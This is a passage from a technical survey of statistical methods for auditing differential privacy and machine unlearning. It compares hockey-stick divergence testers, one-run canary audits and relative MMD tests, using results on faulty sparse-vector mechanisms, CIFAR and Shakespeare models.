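At ε = 1, 73.1% of the samples come from Q, so a classifier that always answers "Q" is right 73.1% of the time, which corresponds to a divergence of zero. The marked set in the example above contained 36% of P and 8% of Q. A classifier that answers "P" for those outputs and "Q" for all others is right 76.9% of the time, and the formula again gives 0.14. Both methods therefore estimate the same quantity, but they find the marked set and allow for chance in different ways.

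DP-Auditorium measures the classifier's accuracy on fresh samples, subtracts a safety margin and compares the resulting lower bound with δ. The margin comes from a standard bound on how far an observed proportion can be from the true one. This bound doesn't require P = Q, so it limits false alarms for every permitted pair and works for δ above 0. An auditor who checks both directions or several pairs of datasets has to divide the allowed error among those checks.

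This safety requires more samples. At 95% confidence and with 500 test samples, the margin on the accuracy is 5.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1 + e gives a margin of 0.20 on the divergence, which is larger than the estimate of 0.14. The tester would need about 1,020 test samples to reject in this example. The margin on the divergence also grows with e^ε, so large values of ε require many more samples.

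An auditor could combine the two methods by choosing the marked set with the kernel formula and judging the counts with confidence limits instead of shuffles. With the Clopper-Pearson limits from the previous section, the 36% could be as low as 30% and the 8% as high as 12%. That gives an ε_LB of 0.9, which is slightly too low to refute ε = 1, although the permutation test in the example rejected it.

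DP-Sniper, another classifier-based tester, works similarly. According to *Statistical Quantification of Differential Privacy* (2021), it uses logistic regression or a small neural network to construct an event that nearly maximises the privacy violation, then derives a statistical lower bound from that event. Kong and colleagues report that DP-Sniper needs millions of samples, and their attempts to run it never finished.

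### Six faulty mechanisms

Ribero and colleagues compared their test with DP-Auditorium's on six *mechanisms* (randomised analyses) known to be less private than claimed. Four are faulty versions of the *sparse vector technique*, which finds which queries in a long series have answers above a threshold. Lyu, Su and Li (2016) analysed six published or proposed versions in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, and found that SVT1 and SVT2 are correct and SVT3 to SVT6 are not. A correct version adds noise to the threshold and to every answer, reports only "above" or "below", and stops after a fixed number of "above" reports. The "below" reports then cause no extra privacy loss, which makes the technique attractive and easy to get wrong. The other two mechanisms compute an average and add Laplace noise to it.

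The table shows how often each tester flagged each mechanism, with 500 and with 5,000 samples from each of two neighbouring datasets.

| Mechanism | Fault | Kernel test, 500 | DP-Auditorium, 500 | Kernel test, 5,000 | DP-Auditorium, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVT3 | releases the noisy answer instead of "above" | 9.5% | 0% | 17.5% | 0% |
| SVT4 | adds too little noise to the answers | 7.0% | 0% | 9.0% | 0% |
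| SVT5 | adds no noise to the answers and never stops | 78.5% | 0% | 99.5% | 1.0% |
| SVT6 | adds too little noise and never stops | 8.5% | 0% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Mean 1 | uses the exact number of records throughout | 97.0% | 76.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean 2 | uses the exact number of records for the average only | 100% | 7.1% | 100% | 71.7% |

The kernel test did at least as well as the older one in every row, and much better on SVT5 and the second mean. The fault in SVT5 is also severe. Suppose two queries have the answers 0 and 1 on one dataset and 1 and 0 on its neighbour. Since SVT5 compares both answers with the same noisy threshold and adds no other noise, it can report "below, above" for the first dataset but never for the second. A few hundred samples can reveal this kind of difference, where an output is fairly common under P and impossible under Q.

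The kernel test usually missed the other three sparse-vector variants. SVT4 satisfies differential privacy, but its ε is (1 + 6c)/4 times the claimed value, or 1.75 times for c = 1. SVT3 and SVT6 do not satisfy it for any finite ε, yet the test missed each of them in more than four out of five trials, even with 5,000 samples. Detection rates such as 9.5% imply at least 200 trials per entry. If there were 200, SVT4's detection rate of 7.0% is statistically compatible with the 5% false-alarm rate that the test allows when P = Q.

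Low detection rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the test flags a correct mechanism at the same ε. In the survey example, a correct mechanism would fail the test more than a third of the time, more often than SVT3 did. The comparison included only faulty mechanisms, although SVT1 and SVT2 could have served as controls. Kong and colleagues did run correct mechanisms, and none of their testers flagged any.

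Ribero and colleagues call it noteworthy that their rejection rate for SVT3 exceeded the 5% level at all. The blog post goes further, reporting that the framework detected violations in SVT3 with only a few thousand samples, while techniques like DP-Auditorium needed millions to approximate the same detection rate. The framework did detect violations with 5,000 samples, but only in about one in six trials. The comparison with DP-Auditorium does not match the earlier work. The AISTATS paper attributes the millions of samples to DP-Sniper, and Kong and colleagues' hockey-stick tester never detected a violation in SVT3 in ten runs at either of two values of ε, even with 500,000 samples.

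DP-Auditorium's zeros for SVT4, SVT5 and SVT6 also come from the small samples. With 50,000 or more samples, Kong and colleagues detected all three in ten out of ten runs at ε = 1, but in none or almost none at ε = 0.01. The newer paper does not give the ε used in its comparison, so the two sets of results can't be compared exactly. The kernel test finds some faults with far fewer samples, but it would be too slow on the largest samples the older test can use.

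Such testers can be useful even to experts. Kong and colleagues believed that SVT4 was private at its claimed ε and were puzzled when their tester kept flagging it. They reread the paper by Lyu and colleagues and found that the tester was right. The tester also flagged a mean estimator that they had written as a correct example, because they had forgotten to divide the privacy allowance between the numerator and the denominator.

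### Why not use it for every comparison?

Ribero and colleagues advise against using the hockey-stick divergence for general two-sample testing, where the only aim is to detect whether two distributions differ, because other statistics are usually more sensitive. They compared several statistics on a particle physics benchmark in which an energy spectrum decays exponentially under Q and has a small added bump under P. With 5,000 samples from each distribution, the hockey-stick test detected one version of the bump in 3% of trials, while a test based on a regularised Kullback-Leibler divergence detected it in 42%. For a larger bump, the hockey-stick test's detection rate was 25%, compared with 62% for the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard kernel measure that compares the averages of smooth functions.

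A likely reason is that the hockey-stick witness takes only the values 0 and 1, so it ignores how far an output is above or below the limit. A version with a gradual transition detected the larger bump in 39% of trials instead of 25%. Auditors accept the loss of power because a privacy or unlearning claim with ε above 0 permits some difference. A more sensitive general test would reject if it found any difference, including one that the claim allows.

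## What happens when many deletions are audited together?

The audits described so far need hundreds of trained models to answer a question about one photograph. An auditor can learn more from each model by asking about many examples at once, but the statistics are harder because guesses about the same model can depend on each other. Auditors of differentially private training solved this problem first, and the same idea works for unlearning, with some surprising effects on the size of ε.

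### One training run, many coin flips

Steinke and colleagues audit private training with a single model. They use *canaries*, which are examples that the auditor includes or leaves out at random in order to try to detect them:

1. Choose m canaries and flip a fair coin for each. Heads puts the canary into the training data.
2. Train one model.
3. Give each canary a score, such as how well the model fits it.
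4. Guess "included" for the canaries with the highest scores and "left out" for those with the lowest, and abstain on the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

Before the auditor sees the model, the odds on each coin are even. If training is differentially private with δ = 0, seeing the model changes these odds by a factor of at most e^ε, even for an auditor who knows how all the other coins fell. Each guess is therefore correct with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 75% for e^ε = 3. Steinke and colleagues prove that the auditor is no more likely to make at least k correct guesses than to get at least k heads by flipping a coin with this bias once per guess.

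Suppose 90 of 100 guesses are correct. A success rate of 90% corresponds to an ε of ln 9, or 2.2. To allow for luck, the auditor finds the lowest success rate that would still produce 90 or more correct guesses 5% of the time. That rate is 83.6%, so ε_LB is 1.6. A perfect score on 100 guesses would give an ε_LB of 3.5. This maximum still rises only with the logarithm of the number of observations, but each extra observation now requires one more canary instead of one more model.

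The proof requires the coin flips to be independent. An auditor who treated all the canaries as one group would have to use group privacy, which cancels the benefit of having many canaries. Other researchers had attacked many examples in one model but had not proved that the resulting bound was valid. A positive δ has little effect, adding at most 2mδ to the type I error for m canaries. For 1,000 canaries and δ = 0.00001, the limit is 2 percentage points.

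On CIFAR-10, with a proven ε of 4, this audit gave a lower bound of 1.8 when the auditor could see every intermediate model. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the method's lower bound stays below the true ε even for plain Gaussian noise and with the best parameters. A likely reason is that the limit on correct guesses is exact for procedures like the coin-flip survey, where every answer is equally strong evidence. With Gaussian noise, only a few scores are strong evidence. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a later variant that gives better estimates, in which the auditor guesses which canary from each small set was in the training data.

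### Guessing which half was unlearned

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo adapted this idea to unlearning in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, published in July 2026. Their auditor has a retain set, which is always part of the training data, and a pool of candidate examples divided into batches. Each run has four steps:

1. Choose half of the batches at random.
2. Train an original model on the retain set and the chosen half.
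3. Run the unlearning algorithm with the chosen half as the forget set.
4. Guess from the unlearned model which batches were in the chosen half.

After perfect unlearning, the model has the same distribution whichever half the auditor chose, so the guesses are no better than chance. The auditor never has to retrain a model.

To make the guesses, the auditor first uses calibration runs to learn what logit each candidate example tends to get when it is in the chosen half and when it is not. The auditor fits a bell curve to each case, then adds up the evidence from all the examples in a batch during the evaluation runs. Real logits may not follow bell curves, which can make the guesses worse but does not invalidate the bound, as long as the calibration and evaluation runs are separate.

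As noted earlier, a comparison between two unlearned models costs a factor of two. Let U_A and U_B be the unlearned models after the deletion of halves A and B, and let R be the reference. With δ = 0, every event E satisfies

Pr(U_A ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · Pr(R ∈ E) ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr(U_B ∈ E).

The experiment therefore gives a lower bound on 2ε, which the auditor has to halve.

With only two batches, the chosen half is either the first batch or the second. A guess is correct with probability at most e^(2ε)/(e^(2ε) + 1). If 90% of guesses are correct, e^(2ε) is at least 9, so ε is at least (ln 9)/2, or about 1.1. This bound ignores sampling error. If the 90% came from 100 runs, the true rate might be as low as 83.6%, which lowers the bound on ε to 0.8.

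The same 90% accuracy at telling unlearned from retrained models would have given an ε of 2.2, so the factor of two can substantially weaken the result. The audit may recover some of this loss if the traces left by the two batches shift the models in opposite directions, because the two unlearned models are then further from each other than either is from the reference, and easier to tell apart.

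### Why weak guesses add up to a large ε

There are 20 ways to choose half of six batches, and about e^3,115 ways to choose half of 4,500. The unlearned models for any two of these halves must be within 2ε of each other, even if the halves have no batch in common. This requirement is much stronger than that of private training, which allows the difference to grow with every record that changes.

Suppose the auditor's guesses agree with the true half in at least v places. Take any half A, and consider all the sets of guesses that would score at least v against it. The auditor produces such guesses after the deletion of A at most e^(2ε) times as often as after the deletion of any other half B. Averaging over every possible A and B turns the second case into guesses that have nothing to do with the true half. Hence

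Pr(score ≥ v) ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr(blind guessing scores ≥ v).

The theorem of Sarmasarkar and colleagues has a slightly different form, but with thousands of batches it gives almost the same bound. If blind guessing would reach a typical run's score with probability e^(−160), 2ε must be about 160.

Even modest accuracy can give a large ε_LB. Blind guessing gets 66% of 3,000 guesses right with a probability of roughly e^(−160), so 66% accuracy is enough for an ε_LB of about 80. In a one-run audit of private training, the same accuracy on 3,000 canaries would give an ε_LB of only about 0.6.

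Both figures are correct, but they refer to different claims. A differential-privacy claim limits what the model reveals about each record, while an unlearning claim uses a single ε to limit what it reveals about the whole forget set, so thousands of weak clues all count against the same ε. An ε_LB of 80 means that the traces of all the deleted images together are far greater than the unlearning claim allows. It does not mean that an observer can be nearly certain about any particular image.

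### Results on images and text

For CIFAR-100, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used a small image classifier with an accuracy of about 55%. The pool contained 4,500 images and the retain set 40,500. They tested heuristic algorithms with one image per batch, so each run unlearned 2,250 images. The auditor made 3,000 guesses per run and abstained on the other 1,500 images. The audit used 50 calibration runs and 10 evaluation runs. With ten evaluation runs, a pairwise audit using Clopper-Pearson limits would give a bound of zero even if the attacker made no mistakes.

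The images were divided in two ways. In the *uniform* split, the pool was a random sample of the training images. In the *adversarial* split, the pool and the retain set came from largely different classes, so the retain set contained few or no images similar to the deleted ones.

The other dataset was the text of Shakespeare's plays, used to train a network to predict the next character. The pool contained the text of 33 speaking roles, from a sample of 300, cut into 400 chunks. Each run unlearned 200 chunks, and the auditor made guesses about only the 100 chunks it was most confident about.

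The table gives ε_LB for the four heuristic methods. Gradient ascent changes the parameters to increase the error on the forget set. The alternating method mixes these steps with ordinary training on the retain set. Both end with further training on the retain set.

| Method | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100, adversarial | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
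| Gradient ascent | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Alternating ascent and descent | about 100 | 0 to 66 | 0.17 to 14.4 |
| Hessian-based update with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

All four methods fail badly on CIFAR-100 under the uniform split. After further training on the retain set, the model correctly classified about 59% of the forget set and 53% of new images. Over thousands of images, that six-point gap is strong evidence that the model trained on the forget set. In the adversarial split, the model got only about 2.5% of the forget set right, because it had gone on training without those classes, but the bound was still 84. A model's errors can show which deleted images it once trained on, even when it gets nearly all of them wrong.

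The bounds for the two datasets are on different scales. For Shakespeare, an ε_LB of 16.1 from 100 guesses requires about 88% of them to be correct, compared with 66% for the much larger CIFAR-100 bounds. The highest bound Shakespeare could have given, with every guess correct, is about 34.

Gradient ascent appears to work on Shakespeare and fail on CIFAR-100, and the amount of ascent may explain this difference better than the type of data. The step size during ascent was 0.05 on Shakespeare and 0.001 on CIFAR-100. On Shakespeare, the alternating method fell to 0.17 only when it combined the heaviest weight on ascent with the longest ascent phase.

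The bounds were generally higher under the uniform split. Sarmasarkar and colleagues attribute this to features that the pool shares with the retain set, which help the model keep what it memorised. This explanation fits the alternating and Hessian-based methods, but it is at best incomplete, because the other two methods had slightly higher bounds under the adversarial split.

The auditor's settings also affect the result. For gradient ascent under the uniform split, the bound was 30 with 200 guesses, 90 with 2,000 and 67 with 4,000. More guesses add evidence until the auditor has to include images for which the model provides almost none. Changing the score from the logit to the model's error, or taking the median over runs instead of the mean, usually made much less difference.

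### The Hessian method and its certificate

The highest bound, 142.5, is for a certified method proposed in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). The method takes a Newton step, which uses the *Hessian* (a table of the loss's curvatures in all directions), and then adds Gaussian noise. Sarmasarkar and colleagues say the certificate was proved only for convex losses, and they attribute the failure to the neural network's non-convex loss.

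Zhang and colleagues in fact claim a certificate without convexity, but under other conditions. Training must keep the length of the parameter vector below a limit C. The method must add a constant λ to the curvatures that is larger than the largest curvature in absolute size. The distance between the result of the step and the retrained solution is then at most

2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min),

where M limits how fast the curvature changes and λ_min is the smallest curvature. The noise has to be large enough to hide this distance.

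The audited version did not meet these conditions. It set λ to 0.0005 and the noise's standard deviation to 0.001, without calculating either from the bound. When λ_min is zero or negative, as is usual for neural networks, the bound is at least 2C. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation would have to be nearly ten times C, so 0.001 would suffice only for a parameter vector with a norm of at most about 0.0001. The audit therefore refutes any small ε for the method as Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran it, but it does not contradict the theorem.

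The theorem is of little use here. Two models of length at most C are at most 2C apart, so a company could skip the Newton step, add the same noise to the original model, and get an equally good certificate.

More noise lowered the audit's bound, ε_LB, but made the model much less accurate. Raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.005 reduced ε_LB from 142.5 to 28.5, and accuracy on new images from 51% to 42%. At 0.01, ε_LB was 0.2 and accuracy was 19%. With the original noise, the model had hardly forgotten anything, since it correctly classified 67% of the forget set and 69% of the retain set.

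### Certified methods and the limits of six batches

Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited model clipping on CIFAR-100 with certificates of ε = 1, 10 and 100,000. The lower bound was about zero every time, even after the first noisy step. (Koloskova and Koyejo also helped to design model clipping.)

A certificate of ε = 100,000 guarantees almost nothing, so an audit result of zero suggests that the algorithm forgets far more than its proof shows. The proof has to cover the distance between any two clipped models, including models with nothing in common, whereas the audited models differed only in which half of a small pool they had been trained on. At this ε, the algorithm clipped the parameter vector to a length of 0.225 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every parameter. The network's layers contain roughly 270,000 parameters, so the noise vector is typically about 0.5 long,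 more than twice the length of the clipped parameter vector. The algorithm repeats this step about 4,000 times.

However, the audit could not have refuted most of these certificates. It used six batches of 750 images, so there were only 20 ways to choose half of the batches. Even an auditor who named the right half in all 100 evaluation runs would have shown only that 2ε is at least 6.4, or ε at least 3.2. That would have refuted the claim of ε = 1, but not the claims of 10 and 100,000.

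The audit used so few batches because the noise hides the effect of a single image so well that guesses about thousands of individual images would be little better than chance. Larger batches combine the evidence from many images. For the certified methods, the auditor also considered all the batches together and fitted separate bell curves for each of the 20 ways to choose half of them, using 50 calibration runs for each. This would be impossible with thousands of batches.

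The different batch sizes exaggerate the contrast between certified and heuristic methods. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited gradient ascent with larger batches, and its highest bound fell as follows:

| Images per batch | Highest ε_LB for gradient ascent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90 |
| 10 | 65 |
| 100 | 13 |
| 500 | 1.3 |

An audit with batches of 500 would have made gradient ascent look almost acceptable. The gap between zero and 80 is partly due to the difference between batches of 750 images and batches of one. There is good evidence that the heuristic methods fail, but we would need to test them and model clipping on the same batches to measure fairly how much better model clipping is.

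A further experiment makes the near-zero results harder to interpret. Sarmasarkar and colleagues weakened model clipping until its certificate no longer applied, using a clipping length of 5 and noise of only 0.0001. Just after the first unlearning step, their auditor, guessing batch by batch, still found only 0.11 with batches of 750 and 0.007 with batches of 100, so this attack would hardly reveal that the guarantee was gone.

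The lower bounds for rewind-to-delete were also small, though higher than those for model clipping. Its certificate requires full-batch training, and the original model trained this way had an accuracy of only about 4% on CIFAR-100. This made the test easy, because the model had learned little that deletion needed to remove.

### How much of the gap is slack in the proof?

To find out whether cautious proofs or weak audits explain the low values, Sarmasarkar and colleagues turned to convex losses, where it is possible to calculate what the models reveal. They audited two methods:

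- The Newton step of Sekhari and colleagues, on a loss with a cubic term and a single parameter.
- Output perturbation of a clipped linear-regression model.

They chose the data to make the deleted points as influential as possible. In the first experiment, for example, all the retained points were at zero and all the deleted points were at −10. They compared the unlearned models directly with the reference in Sekhari and colleagues' definition, so they did not need to halve the result.

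The auditor saw the model parameters directly. It fitted a bell curve to 50 models of each kind, then ran the test on 200,000 simulated models drawn from the two curves. The confidence limits account for sampling error in the simulated draws but not for errors in the fitted curves. This omission matters most when ε is small. At a certified ε of 0.1, the two curves should be only about a tenth of a standard deviation apart, but estimating that gap from 50 models of each kind leaves an uncertainty of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

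In the table, the "actual ε" is calculated from the noise and the distance between the two curves, using δ = 0.01, the value that fits the listed noise levels. The pairwise audit uses error rates and Clopper-Pearson limits, and the last column applies the new theorem with two batches.

| Method | Certified ε | Actual ε on these data | Pairwise audit | New theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton step | 5 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
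| Newton step | 50 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| Newton step | 100 | 9.3 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Output perturbation | 5 | about 5 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Output perturbation | 50 | about 50 | 9.5 | 8.1 |

For the Newton step, most of the gap is slack in the proof. The deleted points moved the model only 22% as far as the proof allows, and this was the largest share that Sarmasarkar and colleagues found in a search over many settings. With a logistic loss, the share was at most 0.003%, and the audit gave zero. For output perturbation, the deleted points moved the model about as far as the proof allows. The certificate is then nearly exact, and the whole gap between 5 and 1.5 is due to the auditor. (These distances determine which results belong to which method, in agreement with the paper's remark that output perturbation gives the much tighter bound.)

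A different threshold would have closed most of that gap. The pairwise auditor assigns each model to the likelier curve and is wrong about 19% of the time. A threshold that only one in 10,000 reference models exceeds would give an ε_LB of about 4.3 with the same number of simulated models.

At ε = 50, the number of samples limits the pairwise auditor's result. With 100,000 samples on each side, the auditor cannot get above about 10.2, as shown in the earlier table of ceilings. Its result of 9.5 is close to this ceiling, although the actual ε is five times as high.

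The new theorem's lower bound on ε is looser when there are only a few batches, because it limits the probabilities of a correct guess and a wrong guess separately, without using the fact that they add up to one. In the earlier example with two batches and 90% correct guesses, the theorem would give an ε_LB of only 0.48 instead of 1.1, even with an unlimited number of runs. Part of the auditor's weakness therefore comes from this calculation, which could be corrected without training any more models.

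Nobody has done the equivalent calculation for model clipping. The convex results suggest that both explanations contribute, but they can't show how much each contributes, because the distance between two neural networks after thousands of noisy steps has no simple formula.

### Why δ above zero defeats the method

All these neural-network results are for δ = 0. Sarmasarkar and colleagues extended their theorem to positive δ and found that the extended version becomes useless with thousands of batches.

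The proof applies the (ε, δ) inequality separately to every answer sheet, meaning every way of marking the batches as "in", "out" or "abstain", and adds δ each time. With 4,500 images and 3,000 guesses, there are about e^4,935 answer sheets, so even a δ of one in ten billion, or e^(−23), adds up to about e^4,912. Multiplying this by the blind-guessing probability of e^(−160) still leaves about e^4,752. The theorem's upper limit on the probability of a high score is therefore far above 1. Since every probability is below that limit, no score can refute the claim.

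This is a weakness of the proof rather than of the experiment. An auditor can treat all the answer sheets with a score of at least v as a single event and add the allowance only once. The step from one unlearned model to another through the reference turns δ into (1 + e^ε)δ, as in the calculation for two deletions under group privacy. The inequality for blind guessing becomes

Pr(score ≥ v) ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr(blind guessing scores ≥ v) + (1 + e^ε)δ.

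For a claim of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the last term is about 0.00004. The audit of gradient ascent on CIFAR-100 averaged about 66% correct guesses over ten runs, so at least one run must have scored that high. If the claim were true, the probability of any of the ten runs doing so would be below 0.0004. The experiment therefore refutes the approximate claim as well as the pure one.

This version is limited because its last term grows with e^ε. At δ = 0.00001, the term exceeds 1 once ε is above about 11.5, and any score then satisfies the inequality. Bounds such as 80 and 142.5 therefore apply only to claims with δ = 0. With a positive δ, the same runs can rule out only modest values of ε.

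## Is a retrained model the right standard of comparison?

Audits that compare unlearned with retrained models assume a single distribution of retrained models. But a developer can retrain on the same retain set for more or fewer epochs, or with larger or smaller batches, and each recipe gives a different distribution. Ribero and colleagues found that, as a result, a sensitive test can flag genuine retraining as readily as failed unlearning.

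### The experiment on CIFAR-10

Ribero and colleagues trained a small network, with two convolutional layers followed by two dense layers, on 90% of CIFAR-10 for ten epochs in batches of 128 images. The forget set was ten random images, and they trained the reference models the same way without those images. They produced 5,000 models from each distribution, split them into ten groups of 500, and ran every test once per group.

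Four of the procedures they tested are simplified heuristic unlearning methods, which change only the two dense layers:

- *Fine-tuning* trains further on the retain set.
- *Random labelling* trains on the ten images with random labels, then on the retain set.
- *Pruning* removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the ten images.
- *Selective synaptic dampening* weakens parameters that matter for the ten images but not for the retain set.

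The other two procedures retrain from scratch without the ten images, one for five epochs instead of ten and the other with batches of 256 instead of 128. The table shows how many of the ten trials ended in a rejection. The two-sample columns are for the hockey-stick test, and the last column is for a relative test described below.

| Procedure | Two-sample, ε = 0 | Two-sample, ε = 0.1 | Relative test |
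|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for five epochs | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Retraining with batches of 256 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Random labelling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pruning | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 10 | 10 |

### A correct detection and a wrong verdict

Shuffling does not control false alarms when ε is above zero, so four rejections out of ten at ε = 0.1 would be weak evidence on their own. The ten rejections out of ten at ε = 0 are stronger evidence. If a procedure satisfied ε = 0.1 with δ = 0, no event's probability could differ by more than 5 percentage points between its models and the reference models. With 500 models in each group, a valid 5% test of equality would then reject in at most about half of the trials, and the probability of ten rejections out of ten would be below one in a thousand. Both kinds of honest retraining therefore differ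 from the reference by more than a pure ε of 0.1.

The test correctly detects a difference, because a network trained for five epochs behaves differently from one trained for ten. But neither kind of retrained model was trained on the ten images, so the images influence neither. The formal definition fixes one training algorithm, so a model can fail it either because the forget set still influences the model or because the model was trained with a different algorithm. The test measures the total difference and does not separate these two causes.

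Unlearned models are nearly always trained differently from the retrained models they are compared with. A fine-tuned model, for example, has trained for more epochs after the original ten. Its ten rejections at ε = 0.1 may come from the extra training as much as from the ten images.

### Closer to the original or to the retrained model?

Ribero and colleagues propose comparing three groups of models instead of two. Their null hypothesis is that the unlearned models are at least as close to the retrained models as to the original ones, and rejecting it counts as evidence that unlearning failed. They also justify relaxing the standard with a theoretical result that common unlearning algorithms cannot match retraining exactly.

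The test measures closeness by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The squared MMD between two groups is the average kernel similarity within one group, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between the groups. Let T be the squared MMD from unlearned to retrained models minus the squared MMD from unlearned to original models, and let s be the standard error of T. The p-value is Φ(−T/s). For example, if the two squared MMDs are 0.030 and 0.012 and s is 0.006, T/s is 3 and the p-value is about 0.001, so the test rejects.

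Bounliphone and colleagues developed the method for choosing between generative models. It relies on a theorem that the two estimated distances jointly follow a normal distribution in large samples, provided that the unlearned distribution differs from both of the others. Shuffling cannot replace this theorem, because the null hypothesis allows all three distributions to differ. Ribero and colleagues leave the corresponding theory for their own divergence estimates to future work, so the relative test uses MMD and has no ε. Ribero's blog post presents the relative test and the new divergences as one framework, but the paper's relative test does not use those divergences.

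A hockey-stick version is also hard to test, because showing that one divergence is larger than another requires a lower bound on the first and an upper bound on the second, and these audits provide only lower bounds.

Random labelling and both kinds of honest retraining passed the relative test in all ten trials, while the other three methods failed it in all ten. Ribero and colleagues warn that their simplified implementations are not good enough for ranking the methods.

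### Why pruning and dampening fail

Pruning and dampening almost passed the two-sample test at ε = 0.1, with one rejection each, partly because the test is weak at that setting. Their ten rejections at ε = 0 rule out ε = 0.1 with δ = 0, by the same calculation as for honest retraining. At ε = 0.1, the test counts only outputs with an estimated density ratio above about 1.1, and regularisation pulls the estimates towards 1, so the test can miss moderate differences.

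The original model was probably already close to the retrained one, which would explain the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if a model has not memorised the forget set, leaving it unchanged comes close to retraining. Ten random images among tens of thousands probably left only a faint trace in such a small network. If so, a method that makes small changes to two layers would stay close to the original model and fairly close to the retrained one. The relative test only checks which of the two is closer, and for a nearly unchanged model that is the original.

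The removed data left some trace in the original model, because a model cannot be closer to the original than to the retrained distribution unless those two differ. Ribero and colleagues do not report how the original model does in the two-sample test at ε = 0.1. If it also almost passed, the relative test would be failing pruning and dampening for leaving in something that the two-sample test can hardly detect.

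Faint traces may be common when the forget set is a single example. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models on two datasets, leaving out one example at a time. A membership inference attack on the models' usual outputs missed many of these deletions, even though the examples had certainly been left out. For 7.8% of the examples in one analysis, the attack succeeded only when it used more of the network's internal activations. Luo and colleagues treat the misses as blind spots of the evaluation. Some may instead have occurred because the example hardly influenced the model, in which case the relative test would have almost no difference to detect.

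### What "closer" allows

The relative test sets no limit on how much influence remains. Suppose the auditor computes one score per model, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The MMD then grows with the distance between the two groups' means. The table gives two hypothetical cases, with the retrained models' mean at 0. The attacker sees one model, which is equally likely to be unlearned or retrained, and guesses which it is.

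| Original mean | Unlearned mean | Relative test | Attacker's accuracy | δ needed at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | fails | 58% | 0.001 |
| 3 | 1.4 | passes | 76% | 0.28 |

The model that passes is much easier to distinguish from a retrained model than the one that fails. The data to be forgotten initially influenced the passing model so strongly that removing slightly more than half of that influence was enough to pass.

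The test can also miss complete failures that affect only some requests. Suppose a company retrains for a random 51% of deletion requests and returns the original model for the other 49%. The average similarities used to compute the MMD then lie 49% of the way from the retrained to the original values, so the procedure is closer to retraining and passes. If people can always tell an original model from a retrained one, no δ below 0.49 is valid, however large ε is.

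Luo and colleagues identify a related problem with requests to delete several examples. A partial deletion may look complete if an evaluation compares the unlearned model only with models that kept all of the requested examples. The original model in the relative test is one such model. An auditor could add models retrained with part of the forget set, and require the unlearned model to be closer to full retraining than to any of these.

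The test could also still fail models that were honestly retrained. Suppose the score is the model's confidence on the deleted images, with a mean of 0 for the reference models and 0.5 for the original ones. Retraining for twice as long, without the images, might raise confidence on all images and move the mean to 1. These models would fail because they would be closer to the original models than to the reference. Both kinds of retraining in the experiment involved less training than the reference, since doubling the batch size halves the number of updates per epoch, so the experiment does not show that models retrained for longer would pass. Fine-tuning adds training, so it may have failed for the same reason.

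A pass may also just mean that the auditor had too few models to reject the null hypothesis. An auditor can correct this by reversing the hypotheses, so that an algorithm passes only if its models are significantly closer to the retrained ones, but the reversed test still has no ε.

### Matching the recipe

The auditor could instead train the reference models with the developer's exact recipe. Honestly retrained models then have the same distribution as the reference models, so a permutation test at ε = 0 rejects honest retraining at most 5% of the time. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* similarly recommends that developers state which reference model they used and where it came from, ideally a model retrained without the forget set and with matched hyperparameters (training settings).

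Under the definition by Sekhari and colleagues, the auditor also runs the unlearning algorithm on the retrained models, with an empty forget set. For fine-tuning, this means ten epochs on the retain set followed by the same extra training that the unlearned models received. The only difference is then whether the ten images were present in the first ten epochs, which is what the auditor wants to test. For pruning, an empty forget set leaves nothing to prune, so the side effects of pruning still count as a difference. This seems reasonable, because the algorithm picked the neurons to remove by their response to the ten images, so their absence is evidence of those images.

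Matching the recipe requires more than one original model. Tests that reused a single one underestimated an entry in the NeurIPS competition. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) also found that results can depend heavily on the seed used to train the original model. An outside auditor may not know the recipe at all.

### Allowing for other honest recipes

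An auditor who cannot match the training recipe can measure how much models retrained without the removed data differ when the recipe changes, and use that as a control. The CIFAR-10 experiment includes such a control. At ε = 0.1, pruning and dampening were each rejected once, while retraining with larger batches was rejected four times. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the results don't suggest that pruning or dampening moved the models further from the reference than retraining with a different batch size would. Only fine-tuning appears to have done so. The relative test gave the opposite result for pruning and dampening on the same models.

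However, any allowance this control makes for different training recipes also lets some of the forget set's influence remain. An algorithm could keep as much of that influence as a doubled batch size would hide.

Ribero and colleagues suggest another null hypothesis, that the unlearned models have the same distribution as models produced by *some* procedure that trains from scratch on the retain set. This hypothesis is *composite*, meaning that many different distributions satisfy it. Ribero and colleagues consider a practical test of it an open problem.

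For a short list of recipes, the auditor can simply test the unlearned models against each recipe and reject only if every test rejects. If the true recipe is on the list, its test rejects at most 5% of the time, so the combined test does too. The auditor has to train hundreds of models for each recipe, and can still raise a false alarm if the true recipe is missing from the list.

The hypothesis would be meaningless if it allowed every possible training recipe. A contrived recipe could ignore its data and output copies of the original model, and then no unlearning algorithm could fail. The recipe therefore has to be independent of which examples are in the forget set.

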